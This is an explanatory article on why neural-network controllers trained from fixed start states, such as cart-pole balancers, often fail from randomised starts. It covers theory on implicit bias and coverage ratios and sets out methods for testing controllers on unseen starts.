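# Controllers trained from fixed starting conditions and why they fail from randomised starts

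## Controllers, start states and the generalisation gap

A controller is a rule that turns what a system senses into an action. In a walking robot or a drone, the rule is often a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm finds good weights by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Many experimenters start every trial from exactly the same position, and the resulting controllers often fail when the same machine, under the same physics, starts from somewhere else. Researchers have met this problem in both neuroevolution, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to find a neural network's weights (and sometimes its structure), and reinforcement learning, where a controller is called a policy.

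### A pole on a cart

The usual example is a cart on a short straight track, with a pole hinged on top. The pole can fall left or right, and the controller has to keep it up by pushing the cart. In *Genetic Reinforcement Learning for Neurocontrol Problems*, Whitley, Dominic and colleagues (1993) simulated a cart and pole weighing 1.1 kg together, on a track that ran 2.4 m to either side of the centre. The controller pushed the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons fifty times per simulated second. An attempt failed when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart ran into an end of the track.

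The state of this system at any moment consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It includes the velocities because a pole leaning three degrees needs a different push when it is rising than when it is falling. The simulator needs only the state and the push to calculate the accelerations of the cart and pole, which it uses to advance the system by 0.02 seconds. The new angle is the old angle plus 0.02 times the angular velocity, and the simulator updates the other three numbers in the same way.

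An episode is one run of the system, from a start state to a failure or a time limit. The start distribution is the probability distribution of start states. In fixed-start training, every episode uses the same start state or the same small set of them. Randomised-start training draws a new start state from a range for each episode, and the width of that range matters a good deal. *Cart Pole* in Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning tasks, draws each of the four numbers in the state uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 and stops the episode after 500 steps. The cart therefore starts within 5 cm of the centre and the pole within three degrees of vertical. These starts cover only about 2 per cent of the track, so a perfect score from them is weak evidence that the controller can balance the pole when the cart starts near the end. Users can widen the bounds when they reset the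 simulation.

### Where the start state enters the score

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate controllers, scores them, and breeds from the better ones. In Whitley and colleagues' version, each candidate was a list of 35 weights for a small network, plus one number that governed how it bred. A candidate's fitness was the number of time steps its network ran from a start state before failing. The program ranked the population, picked parents with a bias towards the top, and either spliced two parents' lists together or added random changes to one. The offspring replaced the lowest-ranked candidate. Such an algorithm receives only the fitness score, with no information about which push was the mistake. The score also depends on the start state, since the same network may last for seconds from one state and indefinitely from another.

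Reinforcement learning usually works on a single controller and can correct it in the middle of an episode. Each step yields a reward, and the algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward over the episode. The method that Whitley and colleagues compared with evolution, the adaptive heuristic critic, had two networks. One set the probability of pushing right. The other estimated from the current state how likely failure was and how soon it would come. After each push, the algorithm compared the estimates from before and after. If the predicted outcome had improved, it made that push more probable in that state, and if the predicted outcome had worsened, less probable. It also used the comparison to correct the estimates. The start state therefore affects both the return and which states come up during training, and so where the corrections happen.

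Despite these differences, the two kinds of algorithm climb the same sort of score. Write c for the controller, D for the start distribution and R(c, s) for the expected score of an episode that c begins in state s. Then

J(c; D) = the average of R(c, s) over start states s drawn from D.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard reinforcement learning objective in this form, with the return as R. For evolution, a good example is the fitness that Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2018), in *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution*, used to compare six evolutionary methods. They ran every controller for eight episodes of at most 1,000 steps and took the average fraction survived:

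F = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₈) / 8000,

where t₁ is the number of steps before failure in the first episode, and so on. When the eight starts are always the same eight, F is exactly J for a distribution that gives each of them a probability of one eighth. When the starts are random, F is only an estimate of J from a sample of eight, and the same controller gets a different fitness each time.

The algorithm maximises J, which depends on the start states in D. If D contains only a single upright start, a controller that balances from there achieves the highest possible J, regardless of how it behaves from any other start.

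### The gap and the benefit

Two differences between scores come up again and again in judging such controllers. The generalisation gap compares one controller with itself:

generalisation gap = J(c; training starts) − J(c; test starts).

The randomisation benefit compares two controllers on the same test:

randomisation benefit = J(randomised-start controller; test starts) − J(fixed-start controller; test starts).

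No controller can recover from some starts, so a large gap does not prove overfitting, meaning that the controller has become specialised to its training starts at the expense of others. For example, suppose the cart that Whitley and colleagues simulated starts with the pole upright, 2 cm from the end of the track and moving outwards at 1 metre per second. Their equations imply that a full push the other way slows it at roughly 10 metres per second squared, so it needs about 5 cm to stop and will leave the track whatever the controller does. Their test starts seem to have included many that were impossible to recover from, since even their best network balanced the pole from only 446 of 625 random starts.

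As an invented example, suppose a controller's score is the share of starts from which it balances the pole, and 30 per cent of the test starts are hopeless, meaning that no controller could balance the pole from them. A flawless controller trained from the upright position scores 1.0 in training and 0.7 in the test, so its gap of 0.3 comes entirely from the hopeless starts. A second fixed-start controller scores 1.0 and 0.5, and the hopeless starts account for 0.3 of its 0.5 gap. A controller trained on randomised starts scores 0.68 on the same test, which is 0.18 better than the second controller and close to the maximum possible improvement of 0.2. The hopeless starts lower both controllers' test scores by the same amount, so they don't affect the difference between them.

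A small gap can also mislead. Kirk and colleagues point out that a controller acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. They recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, not replace it.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a video game in which the reward a player collects from an altered position depends partly on how difficult that position is. They therefore trained extra benchmark players on each of the test conditions for comparison. The randomisation benefit uses a similar comparison, but it depends on how well the randomised training went. If that training fails to find a decent controller, the benefit will be near zero or negative even when the fixed-start controller is poor. It is therefore best to look at the two test scores as well as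 the difference between them.

### A change of start is not a change of task

Kirk and colleagues sort reinforcement learning benchmarks by variation in state, dynamics, reward and observation. When a controller balances a pole on a cart, moving the cart a metre to the right before letting go changes only the starting state. Fitting a longer pole changes the dynamics, and requiring the pole to stay up at the left end of the track changes the reward. Giving the controller a camera picture of a repainted cart instead of four numbers changes the observation.

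It is useful in practice to treat changes of start separately from changes in pole length. The best push for a long pole may be wrong for a short one in the same state, so a controller that has no information about the pole's length may have to compromise. A change of start creates no such conflict. If the controller receives the full state, one rule can be the best from every start, because the right push depends only on the current positions and velocities of the cart and pole. If such a controller fails from a start that a better one would have survived, the cause must be its training or a network too limited to hold a good rule.

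The literature uses terms loosely, so a reader who meets a claim of "robustness" has to check what the experimenters varied. *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-level Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) trains cart-pole controllers on pole sizes of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and tests them on 0.4 and 0.6. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (2017) uses a sloping track and variable friction. Both change the physics, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) would class as "dynamics generalisation", as distinct from "task generalisation", where the reward changes. Pagliuca and colleagues also write of robustness to "environmental variations", but in their experiments only the starts vary within a given task. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (2018) describes differing start positions and velocities as a change in the relationship between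 agent and environment. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the start state determines the task, and "start state" and "task" are interchangeable. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is one of the clearer treatments. It lists the start distribution separately from dynamics and reward, and widens it for testing by multiplying each start state by a constant.

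### Two poles, no velocities

Balancing a single pole is too easy to separate good training methods from mediocre ones, and much of the evidence from neuroevolution comes from a harder task that Wieland introduced in 1991, in which the controller must balance two poles side by side on one cart. The poles have to differ in length. Near the vertical, two identical poles respond identically to every push, so no push can close a gap between their angles. With poles of different lengths, the shorter one falls faster and reacts more sharply to the cart, so the controller can use pushes to change the gap.

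In the version that Pagliuca and colleagues describe, the cart weighs 1 kg. The long pole is 1 m long and weighs 0.5 kg, and the short pole has a tenth of that length and mass. Every 0.02 seconds, the controller sets a force anywhere between 10 newtons left and 10 newtons right. It fails if either pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart leaves its 4.8 m track. The full state now has six numbers, but the controller receives only the cart's position and the two angles. *Learning and evolution* (2023) reports that the task takes few evaluations to solve when the velocities are visible. Without them, a single reading doesn't show whether a pole is rising or falling, so the controller needs some memory of earlier readings. Recurrent networks, which feed some of their own past activity back in as input, can provide it. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) notes that the form with hidden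 velocities is also the most popular among researchers who work with reservoir computers, a family of recurrent networks. Success traditionally means 100,000 steps without a failure, a little over half an hour of simulated time.

Pagliuca and colleagues also built two harder variants. In the "delayed" task, the controller acts on readings that are 0.02 seconds old. The "long" task increases the short pole's length and mass to half those of the long pole, which makes the two poles harder to control together.

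Their two start distributions show how much several fixed starts can differ from random ones. Each of the eight fixed starts disturbs one quantity, in one direction or the other, and leaves the other five at zero. The cart is 1.944 m off centre or moving at 1.215 m/s, or the long pole is 6 degrees off vertical, or the short pole nearly 8 degrees. Each random start draws all six quantities at once, from ranges with the same extremes for those four. The random starts fill a six-dimensional box, and the fixed starts are the centres of eight of its twelve faces. None of the fixed starts has a pole already swinging, and none combines an off-centre cart with a leaning pole.

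### Why experimenters fix the start

Fixed starts save computing time. In Igel's *Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning Using Evolution Strategies*, from the early 2000s, finding a single-pole controller took an average of 283 balancing attempts from the upright position and 967 from random starts. The random starts extended to the ends of the track, with the cart moving at up to 1 metre per second, so no controller could have succeeded from some of them. The difference was much bigger in later double-pole experiments by Pagliuca and colleagues. Their fastest method took 395 episodes from one classic start, while the fastest with eight fixed starts took about 192,000 to reach a fitness of 0.9, though the networks were also larger.

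A fixed start is also repeatable. In a deterministic simulator, a deterministic controller gets the same score every time, so one episode is enough to rank it and others can reproduce the score. That made it easy to compare methods across papers, and the double-pole task became a standard benchmark, used largely to count how many evaluations a method needs to find a solution. Pagliuca and colleagues report that most earlier studies scored each network on a single episode. In reinforcement learning, the usual benchmarks were Atari video games and simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. Kirk and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers in this field similarly tested their controllers on exactly the environment in which they had trained them.

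## Why training from one start leaves most of a controller's behaviour undetermined

A controller trained only from an upright start can earn a perfect training score whatever it would do in states that no training episode reaches. Its choice of push in those states doesn't affect the score, even though some pushes would keep the cart on the track and others would send it off.

When several controllers perform equally well on the task, which one training produces depends on the algorithm. Policy gradient methods, a large family in reinforcement learning, repeatedly adjust a controller in the direction that raises its return fastest. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyses the simplest kind of controller, a table with one entry for each pairing of a state and an action. The gradient for an entry is proportional to the share of time the controller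 spends in that entry's state. If the controller never visits a state, the gradient for that state's entries is zero and they keep the values they had before training.

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update made in one state also changes the controller's pushes in others. Whether those side effects help depends on the network, its initial weights and the size of the updates. Evolution uses no gradient but has a similar problem. If a mutation changes the pushes only in unvisited states, it leaves fitness unchanged, so harmful and helpful mutations of this kind survive equally often. An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one solution rather than another when both score equally well in training.

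### A linear system with infinitely many perfect controllers

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, worked out this bias for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory that is simple enough for exact answers. The state x is a list of D numbers. The controller is a matrix K, which turns the state into a control u = Kx. The next state is

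x′ = Ax + Bu = (A + BK)x,

where the matrix A describes how the state moves by itself and B how the control moves it. The aim is to bring the state to zero. In the main version that Razin and colleagues analysed, an episode of H steps costs

cost = |x₀|² + |x₁|² + … + |x_H|²,

where |x|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the state. Training minimises the average cost over the training starts.

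The usual version of the problem also charges for the size of the controls. Razin and colleagues dropped that charge and gave the controller as many independent controls as the state has numbers, so that it can cancel any motion in a single step. The lowest cost then comes from sending every training start x₀ straight to zero:

(A + BK)x₀ = 0.

For a state of D numbers, one training start gives D equations, but K has D² entries. If the state has 12 numbers, K has 144 entries and only 12 equations to determine them, which leaves 132 free. More generally, K remains underdetermined whenever the training starts don't span the state space, meaning that some states can't be built by scaling and adding the training starts.

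Razin and colleagues measured this undetermined behaviour by testing a controller on starts at right angles to all the training starts. They recorded the squared length of the next state, which would ideally be zero, and divided it by the result for a baseline controller that is perfect on the training starts and applies no control in the other directions. A ratio of 1 means that the trained controller does no better than the baseline on the new starts, and 0 means that it handles them perfectly.

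### Two cases in two dimensions

Suppose the state has two numbers, B is the identity matrix (so the control adds directly to the state), and K is zero before training. The only training start is e₁ = (1, 0), and the test start is e₂ = (0, 1).

If A is also the identity, an uncontrolled system stays where it is. The first episode from e₁ never leaves the line through e₁, so the gradient changes only how K responds to states on that line. Every later episode therefore stays on the line too. Training ends with a controller that sends e₁ to zero in one step. From e₂, the same controller applies no control, so the system never leaves e₂.

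Now let A swap e₁ and e₂, so that an uncontrolled system alternates between them, and set the horizon H to 2. Let p be the amount of e₂ that one step produces from e₁, and q the amount of e₁ that one step produces from e₂. Both are 1 before training. The other two entries of A + K are zero and stay there. An episode from e₁ goes to p·e₂ and then to pq·e₁, so

cost = 1 + p² + p²q².

The gradient is 2p + 2pq² = 4 for p and 2p²q = 2 for q. One gradient step of size 1/4 takes p from 1 to 0 and q from 1 to 0.5. The controller now handles e₁ perfectly. From e₂ it moves the system to half of e₁, which cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.25, even though no episode started at e₂.

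Training stops once p reaches 0, because the system no longer visits e₂ and the gradient for q is zero. The controller therefore learned about e₂ only while it still made errors from e₁. A longer horizon gives it more visits to e₂ before p reaches 0. With a horizon of 8, one step of size 1/40 again makes the controller perfect from e₁ and leaves a squared error of 0.04 from e₂. This error equals the bound that Razin and colleagues prove for this case.

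The size of the gradient step also matters. At horizon 2, if the steps are very small, p shrinks to zero before q has moved far, and the squared error from e₂ ends at about 0.57. This is more than twice the earlier error, although the task, the start, the algorithm and the perfect training score are the same. Much worse controllers can also get a perfect training score. One example sends e₁ to zero but multiplies e₂ by 1.1 at every step, so a system that starts at e₂ grows without bound. An evolutionary algorithm that scored controllers only from e₁ would also give this controller a perfect score.

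### From two dimensions to many

Razin and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises the case where A is the identity. If K starts at zero, then throughout training it applies no control to any state at right angles to every state visited in training. In this setting, a controller cannot extrapolate to directions the system never explored. If K started from random numbers, its response in those directions would stay random.

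A similar limit applies to inferring a controller from an expert's actions. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) considers an observer who tries to work out an expert controller's objective by watching it act. The observer can be sure of predicting the expert's first action only in states that lie on the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the observed states. After a single observation, this includes only the observed state itself. Prior knowledge widens the guarantee, which covers every state if only the linear part of the objective is unknown.

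Proposition 2 extends the swap to D dimensions, with a system that moves from e₁ to e₂, on to e₃ and so on, and finally back to e₁. For horizons divisible by D and a suitable step size, training from e₁ alone gives a ratio of at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)².

With five numbers in the state and a horizon of 5, the bound is 0.64. It doesn't fall below 0.03 until the horizon reaches 45, and it approaches zero only as the horizon goes to infinity.

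This result differs from underdetermined linear regression, where gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest weights. Here, the solution with the smallest weights is the baseline that does nothing in unseen directions, and policy gradient converges to a different solution. A penalty on large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, would therefore pull the controller towards that baseline.

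These two propositions cover systems chosen to explore either very thoroughly or not at all. Theorem 1 covers a more typical system, where the entries of A are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Given enough steps, such a system almost certainly visits every direction from any start. Razin and colleagues prove that in this case a single gradient step reduces the error in unseen directions on average, and also with high probability when the state has enough dimensions.

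For five dimensions and a horizon of 5, the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about one part in 65 billion, even at the largest step size it allows. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted step size shrinks faster than exponentially as the horizon grows. They also note that the theorem covers only the first gradient step, applies only to matrices with normally distributed entries, and measures the error after one step of the system rather than the cost of the whole episode. The theorem is best read as a proof that the effect exists and is in the right direction.

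Their simulations show a much larger effect. With five dimensions and a horizon of 5, they trained controllers to almost exactly the lowest possible training cost, in 20 runs for each setting. Controllers for the identity system did not extrapolate at all, while those for the shifting and random systems extrapolated substantially, though imperfectly. Extending the horizon to 8 improved the results, but training became unstable at much longer horizons. The theory does not explain why controllers often extrapolated worse for random systems than for shifting ones.

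### A pendulum and a quadcopter

Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two non-linear systems. One network had to bring a pendulum to rest upright by applying a torque. They trained it from two starts, with the pendulum at rest about 29 degrees to one side of upright or the other, and tested it from five other positions, including horizontal and hanging straight down. After five simulated seconds, the pendulum was within 3 degrees of upright every time. Their equations didn't limit the torque, so the network could push the pendulum straight up, which is easier than swinging it back and forth to build up speed.

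For comparison, Razin and colleagues trained a network of the same design with an extra term that rewarded it for failing from the five test positions. It brought the pendulum upright from both training starts but left it hanging from all five test positions. Success from the training starts therefore does not rule out a very bad controller, although ordinary training found a good one. They attribute ordinary training's good result to exploration. An untrained network produces controls close to zero, so early in training the pendulum falls and passes through the low positions that appear in the test.

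The quadcopter, whose state has twelve numbers, had to hover at a height of 1 metre. Training used seven starts at heights from 0.75 to 1.25 metres, and the test used five starts at 0.5 metres. Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation in both problems as near-perfect, but the final states they list for the quadcopter are more mixed. After one simulated second, three of the five flights ended within 4 cm of the target height and a fourth ended at 0.88 metres. The fifth was at 0.5 metres and falling at about 3 metres per second. In a repeat with additional starts at 0.25 metres, all five flights from that height ended with the quadcopter falling at 1.4 metres per second or more.

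Another experiment by Razin and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They trained a quadcopter controller from four starts half a metre to each side, plus one at the target, and tested it at sideways distances of up to 1.25 metres. All five test flights ended within about 20 cm of the target, although four were tilted by more than 30 degrees. A falling quadcopter does not drift sideways, so early training would not have taken it to those distances. The network may have continued a pattern it learned between the training starts. The researchers conclude that non-linear systems need a better measure of exploration than a list of visited states.

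Their work does not fully cover controllers trained by trial and error. Their theory assumes that the algorithm can calculate the gradient exactly from the system's equations, but much of reinforcement learning has to estimate it from sampled episodes. They also did not study evolutionary algorithms.

### The coverage ratio

A separate line of theory concerns when training from one start distribution guarantees a good score from another. Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) presents an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal controller, provided it can restart the system in states drawn from a suitable distribution. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page that traces later work of this kind, describes the requirement as an oracle for the states that the optimal controller visits. This requirement is hard to meet because those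 states are usually unknown until someone has found the controller.

Agarwal and colleagues state the dependence precisely for a controller stored as a table. Let μ(s) be the probability that a training episode starts in state s. Let d*(s) be the share of time that the best controller spends in s when it begins from the test starts, with later steps counting for less. Then

shortfall on the test starts ≤ [1 / (1 − γ)] × [largest value of d*(s) / μ(s)] × G.

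The shortfall is the best controller's return minus the trained controller's. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks. G is the largest improvement in the training score that the gradient predicts from switching to any other controller, so it approaches zero as training converges.

The middle term is the coverage ratio, which Agarwal and colleagues call the distribution mismatch coefficient. It appears because the shortfall weights the trained controller's mistakes by how often the best controller visits each state, while the gradient weights them by how often training visits it. If the best controller spends 10 per cent of its time in a state where only 1 per cent of training episodes start, the ratio is at least 10. At a ratio of 10, the training gradient must be ten times smaller to give the same guarantee as at a ratio of 1.

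If the best controller visits a state where μ is zero, the ratio is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that this kind of ratio is finite only when the training distribution gives nonzero probability to every state that the target distribution does. With a single training start, μ is zero at every other state, so the ratio is infinite unless the best controller never leaves the starting state. The trained controller may still work when the ratio is infinite, but the theorem can't establish whether it will.

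Better optimisation does not easily remove the dependence on the ratio. Agarwal and colleagues prove that methods that follow the plain gradient cannot avoid it, even when the gradient is exact. Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, for which the gradient can be almost zero. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, avoids the dependence when the controller is stored as a table and every quantity is exact. When an approximation such as a limited set of features replaces the table, their simplest bound again includes the ratio, multiplied by the approximation error.

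The formula also gives a reason to vary the starts in training even when only one start matters in use. The best controller passes through many states from that start, and a wider training distribution can cover them directly. Agarwal and colleagues also note that optimising under one distribution may help performance under another.

Training can achieve coverage without visiting every physical state. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) change only the start distribution within one fixed environment. They bound a controller's loss by a quantity that grows with the share of time it spends in histories (records of past observations and actions) that it did not meet in training. They then show how a controller can avoid much of that loss by treating different histories as equivalent.

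One example is a search for a hidden goal on an endless grid, where the only feedback is "warm" or "cold". Training starts lie within three steps of the goal, and test starts lie further out. A controller that memorises the right move for each history fails at a new distance. One that sorts its histories into eight directions of travel can use the same rules at any distance, because far starts lead to the same eight categories as near ones. A single start can be enough for such a controller, but the training score alone does not guarantee that training will find one.

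### When the training score prefers the wrong controller

In the cases so far, a controller that works from every start has at least tied for the best training score. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can also score below the best. They define an instance as a copy of an environment in which the start and the outcome of every chance event are fixed in advance, so repeating the same actions always gives the same result.

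A row of slot machines illustrates the problem. Suppose there are ten machines, one of which pays out on 60 per cent of plays and the others on 40 per cent (the numbers are invented). The best general rule is to play the 60 per cent machine every time. In a single instance, though, the machines that pay at each step are fixed, and on 99.6 per cent of steps at least one pays. A controller that learns which machine to play at each step therefore wins almost every time in training. On a fresh instance, its memorised choices are little better than random and win about 43 per cent of plays. More training on the same instance favours this controller further.

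Bertran and colleagues prove that the same conflict can arise more generally when training reuses a finite set of instances. The controller with the highest training score may need to recognise which instance it is in, and the controller that is best on new instances may score lower in training. The conflict requires some randomness or hidden information. With a fully visible state and deterministic physics, one rule is best from every start, so the general controller can still achieve the top training score.

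In the double-pole task without velocities, the controller receives no direct measurement of how fast the poles are moving. Both poles are at rest in the eight fixed starts that Pagliuca and colleagues used, so a controller trained on them can push from the first step without estimating the poles' speeds. A controller meant for random starts has to spend its first few steps estimating them, which doesn't help on the eight fixed starts and may worsen its performance there.

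Bertran and colleagues also bound the expected difference between a controller's score on n training instances and its score on the whole environment:

expected gap ≤ √(2C² × I / n).

C is the range of possible returns, and I measures how much information the trained controller carries about the instances it trained on. For a fixed I, training on a hundred times as many instances makes the bound ten times smaller. If the controller carries no information about its training instances, the expected gap is zero, however many instances there are.

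A 2020 study tested these ideas on *CoinRun*, a platform game in which reaching a coin earns 10 points. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 points on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored lower on those 500 levels, averaging 9.14, but higher on new ones, averaging 9.05. It also took nearly five steps longer on average to reach the coin in the 500 levels, out of a typical 45 to 50, which fits the idea that the other agent had learned to rush through familiar levels. The levels differ in layout and appearance as well as in where things start, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much start states alone matter.

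Bertran and colleagues reduced the gap without adding levels. They split the 500 levels into ten groups, trained a specialised policy for each, and chose actions using the average of the ten policies during both training and testing. This raised the score on new levels to 8.23, still well short of the 9.05 from training on unlimited levels.

### When one long trajectory is enough

A fixed start sets only the first state of an episode, and over thousands of steps the system could pass through most of the states that matter. Agarwal and colleagues give a tighter version of their bound in which the denominator of the coverage ratio is the share of time the trained controller spends in each state, rather than the chance of starting there. A single start can then give a finite ratio if the system reaches enough states.

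Some systems reach new directions on their own, as the swap did when it visited e₂, and a penalty on control effort can keep a system moving between directions even under the optimal controller. Razin and colleagues show this by restoring the penalty on large controls in the D-dimensional version of the swap, over an infinite horizon. The optimal controller then removes only about 62 per cent of the state at each step, so the system moves from e₁ to a smaller multiple of e₂, then to a still smaller multiple of e₃, until it has covered every direction. As a result, only one controller is optimal. With the same penalty but A as the identity, the optimal trajectory stays on its original line, and infinitely many controllers are still optimal.

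In balancing tasks, success keeps the system in a small region of states. Once a controller can hold a pole upright, another 100,000 steps mostly repeat states it already handles. The pole leans badly mainly in early training, when the controller is still losing control, and those episodes end soon afterwards. A long episode is therefore weak evidence of wide coverage unless the experimenter has checked which states it contains.

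Random noise in the actions can widen the range of states that training covers. *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments* (2025) recommends gathering data with a control, possibly a randomised one, that explores the state space well, because this encourages controls that work from a variety of states. The way the randomness is generated also affects coverage. In a simplified model, *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) finds that a fixed untrained network produces ballistic trajectories, which keep heading the same way and so can travel far but explore only a narrow path. Drawing a new random network at every step produces diffusive trajectories, which spread out like a random walk.

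In the linear example, adding noise to each control breaks the tie between controllers that have the same cost without it. When A is the identity, the horizon is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the system strays slightly in the direction of e₂, so only a controller that also sends e₂ to zero can minimise the average cost. However, at the beginning of training, the gradient for correcting e₂ is about 300 times smaller than the gradient for correcting e₁.

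A good controller also limits how far noise can push the system. If it halves any deviation at each step, the typical deviation is only 1.15 times the size of the noise added at each step. In a linear system, small deviations are enough to learn from, because the right response scales with the deviation. But practice with one-degree wobbles may be of little use for a pole that leans 30 degrees with the cart near the end of the track. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add noise to their actions during training, whereas a deterministic network in a deterministic simulator, as in much of neuroevolution, has no such noise to vary the states it visits.

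Training from a fixed start also does less harm when the robot's body removes the differences between starts. A low, stable robot dropped from several heights and angles may soon be resting on its feet in much the same position each time. The controller then faces states like those it was trained on, provided that it does nothing disastrous while the robot settles. The simulated four-legged Ant and two-legged HalfCheetah are plausible examples. A pole on a cart has no such resting position within the limits of the task. If the controller responds wrongly to a 1-metre pole that starts 6 degrees off vertical, the pole can pass the 36-degree limit in well under a second, before the system comes near any state from training.

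## Testing a controller on starts it has not seen

A perfect training score is compatible with almost any behaviour from other starts, so only a test can show how a particular controller copes with them. The test has five steps:

1. State the range of starts that the controller must handle.
2. Find the starts in that range from which no controller could succeed.
3. Fix one set of test starts and use it for every controller.
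4. Train some controllers on fixed starts and others on random starts, and test both kinds on both.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

The range of test starts should come from the intended use, and it needs limits on velocities as well as positions. A robot set down by hand begins nearly at rest, whereas a controller that takes over from another one may start with the robot already falling. The difficulty of a start also depends on how position and velocity combine. A pole leaning 10 degrees is an easy start if it is swinging back towards the vertical, but the same lean may be impossible to recover from if the pole is falling outwards.

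### The 625-start test

The best-known test of this kind in neuroevolution comes from Whitley and colleagues. They scaled each of the four numbers in the cart-pole state from 0 to 1 and combined five values of each (0.05, 0.275, 0.50, 0.725 and 0.95) to get 5⁴ = 625 starts. The cart begins at the centre or 1.08 or 2.16 m to either side, with the pole upright or leaning 5.4 or 10.8 degrees either way. A controller's score is the number of starts from which it keeps the pole up for 1,000 steps, or 20 simulated seconds.

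Whitley and colleagues also tried 625 random starts, found similar results, and used these starts for their published comparisons. The comparisons show that a training score can be a poor guide to how a controller performs from other starts. Fifty runs of evolution produced 50 networks, each of which had balanced the pole for 120,000 steps from one random start. In the test, their scores ranged from 24 to 446, with a median of 315.

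Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, applied the test to the double-pole task. According to Hadjiivanov and Blair (2020), in *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution*, the double-pole version varies the cart's position and velocity and the long pole's angle and angular velocity, using the values 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. The middle values differ slightly from the original values, and the short pole's start does not vary. Hadjiivanov and Blair report that NEAT, a popular method that evolves a network's structure along with its weights, produced controllers that handled 286 of these 625 starts. This score is not comparable with a single-pole score out of 625.

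A grid also weights the edges of the range heavily. In 544 of the 625 combinations, at least one variable sits at its lowest or highest grid value. Only about a third of uniformly random starts have a variable that close to a limit. A grid score is therefore exact for the grid but does not estimate the success rate across the range, even if the two happened to be similar for Whitley and colleagues.

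### Starts that no controller could save

The main weakness of the 625-start test is that no controller can succeed from many of the starts. For the single-pole grid, Nicolau, Schoenauer and Banzhaf (2010), in *Evolving Genes to Balance a Pole*, searched every possible sequence of left and right pushes over the first 60 steps, or 1.2 simulated seconds, and found 168 starts from which every sequence failed. An ideal controller could therefore score at most 457. The true maximum may be lower, since they lacked the computing time to search further ahead.

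Their best controller, modelled on networks of genes that regulate one another, succeeded from 422 starts, which is 68 per cent of the grid but 92 per cent of the starts that might be survivable. They compared this with the 446 that Whitley and colleagues reported, but that score came from random starts, and nobody had counted how many of those were starts no controller could survive.

A short calculation can rule out some starts without a search. In one corner of the grid, the pole leans 10.8 degrees and is falling outwards at 1.35 radians per second. (Nicolau and colleagues print this variable's limits in degrees per second, but at such low speeds it would hardly affect the outcome, so the unit must be radians.) The equations of motion imply that a full push in the right direction slows the fall at about 11.4 radians per second squared. Before the pole stops, it will move another

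1.35² / (2 × 11.4) = 0.08 radians,

or about 4.6 degrees. It passes the 12-degree limit whatever the controller does.

Hadjiivanov and Blair did a similar analysis for two poles. They started the cart and the long pole at rest, applied the full force of 10 newtons in one direction until the cart reached the end of the track, and recorded the largest lean from which the pole could still swing up past the vertical. A pole starting at 36 degrees, the failure limit in this task, could not swing past the vertical if the cart started 1.2 m or more from the centre. When the cart started closer to the end, the largest recoverable lean was smaller. The actual limits are stricter than these, because the cart also needs room to stop.

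Hadjiivanov and Blair replaced the 625 starts with 99, which combine nine cart positions within 1.2 m of the centre with eleven long-pole angles within 15 degrees of vertical. They also required 200,000 steps of balance, because they considered 1,000 too few to show a working strategy. Cortex, their neuroevolution method, found a controller that passed from all 99 starts in each of 50 runs. However, evolution continued until a controller passed from all 99, so these starts were used to select the controller and can't show how it handles unseen ones. All the starts also have zero velocities, which excludes many of the dangerous combinations. Hadjiivanov and Blair suggest adding non-zero velocities.

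A limit on cart position also excludes some useful starts. A cart near one end of the track has little room to get under a pole leaning towards that end, but it has almost the whole track if the pole leans the other way. Whitley and colleagues started their single-pole cart 1 cm from the right-hand end with the pole leaning 32 degrees to the left, and switched off the 12-degree failure limit. The best network from each of their two training methods recovered.

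Searches and calculations of this kind prove that some starts are hopeless, but a single successful run is enough to prove that a start is survivable. *Characterization of Human Balance through a Reinforcement Learning-based Muscle Controller* (2023) ran a trained controller for a simulated human body from 10,000 random ankle positions and velocities, and mapped the starts from which the body stayed up for 10 seconds. It also counted the states along each successful path as recoverable. The map shows only what one controller can do, so an experimenter should pool the successes of every controller available. On a level track, the mirror image of a survivable start is also survivable, so if a controller recovers from a lean to the left but not from the mirror-image lean to the right, the controller is at fault.

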